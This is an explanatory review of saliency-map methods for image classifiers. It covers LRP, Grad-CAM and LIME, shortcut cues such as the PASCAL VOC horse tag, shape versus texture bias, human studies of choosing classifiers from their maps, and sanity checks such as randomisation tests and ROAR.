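PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object, so Bach and colleagues could measure how much each classifier used the surroundings. Their outside-inside ratio is the average relevance of the pixels outside the box divided by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \bar{R}_{\text{outside}} \,/\, \bar{R}_{\text{inside}}.$$

The 2019 study specifies that only pixels with positive relevance count. If their relevance averages 0.2 outside the box and 0.5 inside, the outside-to-inside ratio is 0.4.

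The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher classifier than for the network. The Fisher classifier's ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water and sky, and high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which share indoor scenes. It was low for bicycles, cars, motorbikes and sheep. The network's ratio was lowest for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors.

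In the published AP values, the network's lead is smaller in the classes where the Fisher classifier relied more on context. It averages 7 points over the six classes with high Fisher ratios and 13 points over the four with low ones. This suggests that using context did not make the Fisher classifier less accurate, though ten classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and crowded indoor scenes are hard for both classifiers. Context is also unlikely to hurt accuracy on this benchmark. Water, for example, surrounds boats in both the training and test photographs, so it helps identify them, and a classifier gains nothing on the test by ignoring it.

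Bach and colleagues suggested that the causation generally runs the other way, and that the network doesn't need context because it is already accurate enough. They also warned that the Fisher classifier's performance would probably drop on boats out of the water. The 2019 study includes one such case, a shipwreck on land. The Fisher classifier found strong evidence against a boat and classified the image as "aeroplane", while the network's map still had positive relevance along the wreck's outline.

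### Adding and removing the horse tag

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC have a copyright tag at the bottom, because they come from the same online collection. On one of these photographs, almost all of the Fisher classifier's relevance was on the tag, while the network's was on the horse. The Fisher classifier's average map for the class was also bright in the bottom left corner.

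When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher classifier detected a horse.

These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps. The tag covers few pixels, so removing it leaves an ordinary photograph and avoids most of the problem that masking tests have with unfamiliar inputs. The deep network serves as a control, since the same edit barely affected it. Damage to the horse photograph alone can't explain the result, because adding the tag to a picture of a car made the Fisher vector classifier label it a horse.

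To see whether the tag mattered beyond a few examples, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher maps of all the horse photographs in the test set by similarity. They identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

None of this explains why the network is more accurate on horses. The tag is a shortcut that also works in the test photographs, so it raises the Fisher classifier's AP and probably narrows the accuracy gap. Removing the tag from every test photograph and recomputing both AP values would show by how much. The effect is limited because four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, and the Fisher classifier must recognise those in some other way.

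The same grouping method exposed a shortcut in the deep network. To make photographs square, the software had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network used them as a cue. Filling the margins differently strongly affected the network's output. The group had already inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Bach and colleagues had even concluded that the network ignores context, with aeroplanes among the clearest examples.

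### Whether the network recognises sheep by their shape

The evidence about sheep consists mainly of maps for two photographs. The Fisher classifier's relevance was on the wool and the grass, with negative values on a person's face, while the network's relevance was mostly along the edge of the sheep. Bach and colleagues attributed most of the network's lead to its "ability to model the exact shape of the sheep".

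The two photographs may not be typical. Bach and colleagues inferred from them that context was essential to the Fisher classifier's decisions about sheep, but its outside-inside ratio over all sheep photographs was low. AP also depends on how the classifier scores photographs without sheep. It falls whenever, say, a photograph of a cow outranks one of a sheep, and maps of the sheep photographs can't show why the cow's score was so high.

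A bright outline could also have other explanations. There is evidence that some propagation methods trace edges whatever the network has learned. Alternatively, the network may respond to short stretches of edge, such as wool against grass, without combining them into the shape of an animal. A map shows where the relevance is, but not whether the network used shape, texture or colour there. To distinguish these, experimenters have to change one property while keeping the others the same. Bach and colleagues didn't do this for sheep, but later experiments did it for other objects and similar networks.

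Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used 16 categories and started only from pictures that all four networks they tested had classified correctly. They then counted how often people and the networks chose the shape's category rather than the texture's, leaving out answers that matched neither. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

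The AlexNet result is the most relevant to sheep, because CaffeNet has almost the same architecture and was also trained on ImageNet. AlexNet chose the shape 43% of the time, far less often than a network that depended mainly on exact shape should have. However, CaffeNet's further training on PASCAL VOC could have changed how much it depends on shape, and sheep weren't among the 16 categories.

Later work disputes how to interpret these images. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture fills the background as well as the object. As a white background was gradually changed back to the texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "texture" still contains colours and pieces of outline. It also notes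 that Geirhos and colleagues' participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

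| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance without changing the architecture. But the treatments weren't equally strong. By their own measures, with nearly the same filter settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This imbalance may explain part of the difference between 28% and 80%. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges between the pieces.

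The two studies reach different conclusions about texture, but neither supports the idea that these networks depend on an object's exact overall shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the objects were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The bright outlines on the sheep maps would be compatible with the network using local shape, but that is a weaker claim than the one Bach and colleagues made.

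It is also unclear whether using shape more makes a network more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replaced the original textures. Its share of shape choices was 81%, compared with 22% for the standard network, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1%. Much of that loss may have occurred because it never trained on ordinary photographs. A network that trained on both versions and then again on the ordinary one reached 76.7%, only 0.6 points above the standard network.

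They also tested networks that can't use overall shape because each unit's window is at most 33 pixels wide. These networks had the right class among their top five answers for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Training such a network on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC in the same way as CaffeNet would test the claim about sheep. If exact shape is the main reason for the lead, the network should score well below 74% on sheep.

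### Pretraining as a rival explanation

The network also had more training data, an advantage unrelated to its maps. It had learned from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs before training on PASCAL VOC, whereas the Fisher classifier learned from about 5,000 photographs in total.

Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this kind of pretraining by training CaffeNet on the PASCAL VOC 2007 training photographs from different starting weights. From carefully chosen random weights, its average AP over the 20 classes was 53.4%. Their best method without pretraining raised this to 60.0%, the same as Bach and colleagues' Fisher classifier. From ImageNet weights, CaffeNet reached 78.2%. Pretraining therefore added 18 to 25 points, more than the 12-point lead that Bach and colleagues' network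 had over Fisher vectors. That network had about twice as many PASCAL VOC training photographs, which might have helped it somewhat without pretraining, but probably not enough to keep the lead.

The network may have learned about shape from ImageNet, so pretraining and shape could both be part of the explanation. In that case, the architecture alone would not be enough to explain the difference. Bach and colleagues wrote that the Fisher classifier uses context to compensate for its lack of depth, but their comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of pretraining.

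There were smaller differences too. The network trained on ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and worked in colour, while the Fisher classifier used each photograph once, in greyscale. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, had measured both effects on the same benchmark. Their networks in this table learned their features from ImageNet only, and a linear classifier then learned the PASCAL VOC classes from those features:

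| | AP for sheep | Average AP |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Fisher vectors, crops and mirroring | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| Small network, crops and mirroring | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Medium network, crops and mirroring | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Medium network in greyscale, crops and mirroring | 73.7 | 77.0 |

Cropping and mirroring alone raised the Fisher classifier's AP for sheep by 6 points. When both methods used them, the small network, which resembles CaffeNet, led by 16 points on sheep instead of the 24 that Bach and colleagues found. Retraining the medium network in greyscale lowered its AP for sheep by 7 points. So colour and extra training images account for a noticeable part of a lead that Bach and colleagues attributed mostly to shape. The rest of the lead is still substantial, and the networks that hold it learned all their features from ImageNet.

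By 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues also cited pretraining, though to explain why the classifiers used different strategies rather than why their accuracy differed. They noted that ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so the network already had filters for horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL VOC and its tags. They also cited the Fisher classifier's small training set and its division of the image into areas, which lets it link a feature such as the tag to one part of the picture.

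### Varying architecture and pretraining separately

Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) varied both factors in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*. They trained networks to sort faces by gender or into eight age groups, using the Adience collection of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet. They also started VGG-16 from weights trained first on ImageNet and then on about 520,000 faces with known ages.

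They prepared the faces in two ways as well. One method only rotated each photograph to make the face level, and the other also stretched the face towards a standard layout. Training on both versions together gave the best results. These are the accuracies for age after such mixed training, in per cent:

| | Random weights | ImageNet | ImageNet, then faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 54.3 | 52.8 | – |
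| GoogLeNet | 56.2 | 58.5 | – |
| VGG-16 | – | 56.5 | 62.8 |

When both networks started from ImageNet weights, GoogLeNet scored 58.5%, 2.0 points above VGG-16. Pretraining on faces raised VGG-16 by 6.3 points to 62.8%, which put it 4.3 points ahead. Someone who saw only the 58.5% and 62.8% results might attribute the gap to the architectures rather than the pretraining.

But pretraining doesn't always help. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered CaffeNet's accuracy on age by 1.5 points. On gender, VGG-16 was slightly more accurate starting from ImageNet weights (92.6%) than after pretraining on faces (92.2%), perhaps because it had been trained on the face data to estimate age.

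Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the maps to describe what pretraining might have changed. In age prediction, they found that VGG-16 relied more on facial features after pretraining on faces, while the version with ImageNet weights was more easily influenced by clothing and the background. In gender prediction, GoogLeNet used larger parts of the face when it started from ImageNet weights. When it started from random weights, it used isolated features, such as eyebrows and lips for women and the chin and uncovered ears for men.

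Each of these comparisons uses two networks with the same architecture, so differences in resolution or filter size can't explain the differences between their maps. That is a clear improvement on comparing a Fisher classifier with CaffeNet. However, the study shows only a handful of faces and doesn't measure how much the maps would vary between networks with the same kind of starting weights.

Another experiment in the study partly supports the maps for gender. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained GoogLeNet on stretched faces and tested it on faces that were only rotated. Its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 83.5% when it had started from random weights, but only from 91.0% to 89.6% when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. A network that depends on a few isolated features could well be more sensitive to a change in the face's proportions. The test doesn't identify those features, though, because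 stretching changes the whole face.

For age, it is unclear whether any of the 6.3-point gain came from relying less on clothing and background. Pretraining on half a million faces could also have taught VGG-16 to judge wrinkles or facial proportions more accurately, which would raise its accuracy even on photographs without any background. Retraining both versions on tightly cropped faces would help separate the two explanations. If most of the gain came from relying less on clothing and background, the version with ImageNet weights should nearly catch up.

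## Can people pick the better classifier from its maps?

In the cases so far, the researchers who drew the maps also interpreted them. In two studies from 2016, outsiders saw explanations of two classifiers and were asked which classifier was better. They mostly chose the right one, which helped make this use of maps popular. But ranking two classifiers, predicting what a classifier will answer, and stating why one is more accurate are different abilities, and later experiments produced different results for each.

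### Two text classifiers and a snow detector

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that needs only a classifier's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It runs the classifier on each copy $z$ and records the probability $f(z)$ of the class. It then fits a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights minimise

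$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME uses only a few words or patches.

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. The probability falls to 0.3 without the word "Posting", 0.8 without "Host" and 0.2 without either. A constant of 0.2 plus weights of 0.6 for "Posting" and 0.1 for "Host" fits all four values, so LIME would highlight "Posting" most strongly. LIME relies on altered inputs, so it has the same main weakness as masking tests.

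Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of a support vector machine to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. For one version, they removed many features that would not help on other text. "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. The version that kept these features was more accurate on test posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new set of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%).

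Crowd workers then chose the version they thought would perform better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six documents, with up to six important words per explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran four variants with 100 workers each, using LIME or a simpler method and choosing the documents at random or for their variety. Guessing would be right half the time. Workers did well in all four variants, and best with LIME and varied documents. However, no group made the choice without explanations, as Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

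The correct choice was also the version with the lower test accuracy. Removing the words that made the original version look worse lowered test accuracy by 5.4 points. If the workers had used the same judgement to guess which version had the higher test accuracy, they would have been wrong.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. This is good evidence that maps can help people identify a reason for errors, although the same students answered both times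 and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The experiment involved only one classifier, so it didn't test whether people can pick the better of two. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) treats identifying a wrong reason and choosing between models as separate tasks.

### AlexNet against VGG-16

Selvaraju and colleagues compared AlexNet with the deeper VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, where their mean average precision was 69.2% and 79.1% respectively. For each photograph, 54 crowd workers saw the predicted category and a map from each network, without knowing which network was which. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. A positive rating meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable, and guessing would average 0. The average rating was +1.00 with guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative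 values on the way back through the network. It was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map.

Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers couldn't judge the networks by their answers. This isolates the effect of the maps, but it leaves out the errors that make one network less accurate than the other. The study also compared only one pair of networks. People preferred VGG-16's maps to AlexNet's, but researchers would need to test many pairs to learn whether people usually prefer the more accurate network's maps.

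People could favour the better network using guided backpropagation maps, which is puzzling because workers in a companion test couldn't tell which object those maps explained. In that test, 43 workers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it was for. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation, when guessing would give 50%.

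Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that VGG-16's guided backpropagation maps barely changed when they randomized the weights in its upper layers. Such maps can't reflect much of what those layers learned about telling classes apart. Workers may have preferred VGG-16's maps for another reason, such as finer detail, because VGG-16's first filters span 3 pixels and AlexNet's span 11.

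### Choosing among three networks

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people maps from three networks with different accuracies on ImageNet: a Swin Transformer (84.1%), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). The maps were for five photographs on which all three networks gave the same answer. For each photograph, people chose the network they expected to be most accurate on new images. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People were right about 81% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 37% with LIME.

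Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, gave the same task to 60 people, 15 for each of four kinds of map. Before getting any help, people chose correctly 79% of the time with Grad-CAM, 47% with SHAP, 36% with LIME and 21% with integrated gradients. The groups were small, but the differences were large. The three networks were the same for every group, so success depended heavily on the kind of map.

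Even the result for Grad-CAM is close to a best case, because both studies used photographs for which the more accurate networks had more reasonable maps. The researchers call a map reasonable if it highlights several features unique to the class and avoids irrelevant ones such as the background. This selection suits their purpose, which was to find out whether people understand maps that contain useful information. But the scores can't show how often a more accurate network has more reasonable maps. Repeating the task with randomly chosen photographs would show this.

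People could also choose correctly without feeling that they understood the maps. In the 2023 study, before any help, people who saw Grad-CAM maps rated their understanding at about 4.1 out of 7. Those who saw LIME maps rated theirs at 4.3, although they did little better than chance at picking the better classifier.

### Preferring maps that sit on the object

A viewer could get many of these rankings right without knowing anything about either network, by choosing the one whose map lies more on the named object. This works whenever the more accurate network's maps also lie more on the object, even if that has nothing to do with its accuracy.

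There is some evidence that people judge a classifier by whether its map highlights the part of the image they expect. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. For a sound classifier, 30% of those who saw gradient maps said the map highlighted the expected part. The share was 40% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. For a classifier that relied on the background, most people said the map did not highlight the expected part. With both kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for the one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both classifiers.

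*Grad-CAM++* (2017) measured trust by which maps people preferred. It introduced a modified version of Grad-CAM, and 13 people chose whether the old or new map better described the object in each of 250 photographs. The new maps received about 110 votes and the old ones 56, with the rest roughly tied. The study interpreted this as greater trust in the network, but both sets of maps came from the same VGG-16, so there was no difference in accuracy to detect.

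Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation that shows when distrusting irrelevant cues helps a user pick the better classifier. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of each class. They then trained pairs of classifiers with validation accuracies within 0.1 points of each other but test accuracies at least 5 points apart. A simulated user who distrusted predictions based on the artificial features could usually pick the better classifier from LIME's explanations. This worked because the features were no longer informative in the test data. If they had remained informative, relying on them would probably have raised test accuracy.

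On many benchmarks the background remains informative, as water does for boats in PASCAL VOC, so the rule can favour the less accurate network. It can also fail when neither network relies on the background. For example, a viewer following the rule would tend to choose the less accurate of Zhou and colleagues' two versions of GoogLeNet because its maps are finer.

The network people trust most might not be the most accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students looked at gradient maps from three networks, rated how much they trusted the classification, and chose the most comprehensible map. Two of the networks had been through adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to deliberately altered inputs but often lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

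### Predicting what a network will answer

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people and a VGG-16 trained on PASCAL VOC. Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. They could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without them 55.1%, a barely statistically significant difference ($p = 0.045$).

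Random guessing would give 50%, but always answering "yes" would have given 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Six of those detections were correct and four were false. In the other four photographs, the network missed the animal. Across both groups, people mostly expected the network to be correct. They were right on 79% of the correct detections, but only 47% of the false ones and 37% of the misses.

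Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found a similar tendency with 50 people per study. Shown a single prediction on a bird photograph with its Grad-CAM map, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In a harder task, people saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names. They chose the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25%. The table shows the percentage of right choices with Grad-CAM:

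| | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Birds: network's prediction | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet: correct class | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet: network's prediction | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the network was wrong, people were close to chance at finding the correct class. This matters for comparing classifiers, because an accuracy gap comes from the inputs that one classifier gets wrong and the other gets right.

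More faithful maps wouldn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that calculates each class score by adding up the values in that class's map, so people could find its prediction just by choosing the map with the strongest colours overall. On birds, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

These studies also suggest a limit to the rule about objects. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well its Grad-CAM map was localised. But most of their participants didn't see class names, which makes it harder to judge whether a map is in the right place. When Kim and colleagues showed the correct names for ImageNet photographs, people became slightly worse at finding the correct class, perhaps because they favoured well-localised maps.

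Misleading maps can make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than having no maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this effect for uninformative explanations in a similar husky and wolf test, in which the classifier got half of the examples wrong so that people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal.

### Stating why one classifier is better

Maps strongly influence how people explain a network's behaviour. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from those who didn't. People without maps more often named general properties such as colour and background. The researchers didn't test which of these features the network actually used, so the maps may have made people's explanations more accurate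 or only more alike.

To check such explanations, researchers need a network whose predictions have a known basis. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks by adding a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on this shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

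They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Without a warning or any explanation, the median rating was 4 for both networks with a shortcut and sound networks. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 for networks with a shortcut and 4 for sound ones, whether or not people had been warned. The maps therefore helped people rank the networks, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people had not clearly rejected the faulty networks.

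The maps may be part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. On dog photographs with the tag added, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. Maps from three other methods scored higher for the network that relied on the tag, but by no more than 0.07. Even a viewer who knew about the tag could easily conclude from these maps that both networks relied on it. On X-rays of hands, the difference was larger, at 0.09 to 0.21.

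## Tests on images where the informative region is known

The researchers could check the maps against the tag on the dog photographs because they had added it themselves. In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so a surprising map could mean either that the network relies on unexpected pixels or that the map is wrong. Several groups have reduced this ambiguity by making networks or images for which at least part of the right answer is known.

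### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights classifies at chance, so the accuracy gap between it and a trained network of the same architecture is about as large as a gap can be. A saliency method that produces nearly the same map for both networks can't help explain that gap.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after their weights were randomized. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random ones block by block, from output to input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because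 theirs stayed almost the same. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those of guided backpropagation.

Part of this result came from a bug, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation maps the same even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, randomising the last layer, which produces the class scores, still didn't change the maps.

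Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks had random weights, because both methods multiply by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. But the signs of the values changed, so the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A heatmap of absolute values does not show the change in sign.

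Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't use to classify new images correctly. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

### Maps that barely depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in LRP with the αβ-rule, and explained how it arises. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z$ without negative entries. As the number of layers grows, the product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one:

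$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \approx c\,\gamma^T, \qquad Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v \approx (\gamma^T v)\, c.$$

Here $v$ is the relevance at the top of the network, which depends on the class. At the bottom, $v$ affects only the number $\gamma^T v$, which sets the overall brightness, so the pattern $c$ is the same for every class.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.502, 0.498) after five. If it all starts on the second unit, it becomes (0.498, 0.502) after five layers, so the maps for two classes would be almost identical.

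To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps, which is 1 for identical images, was close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The affected methods included LRP with the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1, but not the basic LRP rule or DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative contributions mix. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as Grad-CAM, or only a network's outputs, such as occlusion and LIME, don't have this problem.

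Bach and colleagues used the αβ-rule for some of their maps of a deep network, and Sixt and colleagues note that methods of this kind tend to highlight contours. This weakens the evidence that the network recognised sheep by their outline.

### Why noise can pass the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test can itself mislead. They compared it with a masking test in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test, but in the masking test they did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

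One reason is the measure of similarity. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so noise may account for part of their success.

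Another reason is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the shortcut carried the signal around that layer. A faithful map should hardly change then. Even without shortcuts, regions that strongly activate the untouched lower layers tend to dominate. For example, if two equally large groups of units are given random weights and one group is ten times as active as the other, the less active group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the more active group only about 3% of the time.

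Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can establish whether a map responds to the weights, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. Their conclusion doesn't answer the objection to the αβ-rule, which comes from comparing the maps for two classes without changing the network. Those maps were too similar rather than suspiciously different.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put several objects in each image and trained two networks, each to recognise a different object. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both differed from the maps of a random network. In a photograph with only one object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight the same thing, so guided backpropagation could fail a sanity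 check on such photographs and still be useful on other images.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Passing the randomisation test doesn't guarantee that a map highlights the right pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and test images, and then trains networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall as the share of replaced pixels grows.

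In a control experiment, ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from missing information.

After retraining, the rankings from the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random ones, even though the gradient had passed the other test. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better.

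ROAR is itself biased toward maps whose masks form solid blocks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about a network. Blurring a map can't add such information either, but it makes the mask more like a solid block, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

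A two-pixel example from Song and colleagues shows that ROAR measures how much information about the class a region holds, not how much a particular network relied on that region. Suppose the label depends only on the first pixel, but a network relies on the second, and a map correctly highlights it. Removing the second pixel leaves the label readable from the first, so a retrained network classifies perfectly and the map gets a bad score. A fake map that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible score, whichever pixel the network uses.

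### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether pixels with larger gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with smaller ones. They kept only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network. Then they did the same with the bottom $k$%. Their measure is the difference in test accuracy:

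$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

If the top 10% of pixels allow 50% accuracy and the bottom 10% allow 60%, DiffROAR is −10 points, and the ranking is worse than a random one, which averages zero.

For normally trained networks, DiffROAR varied with the data. It was positive for fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, but about as low as for random rankings on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

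By contrast, the networks that Shah and colleagues trained adversarially had positive values on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised these values further. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had cleaner maps but were less accurate on ordinary test images.

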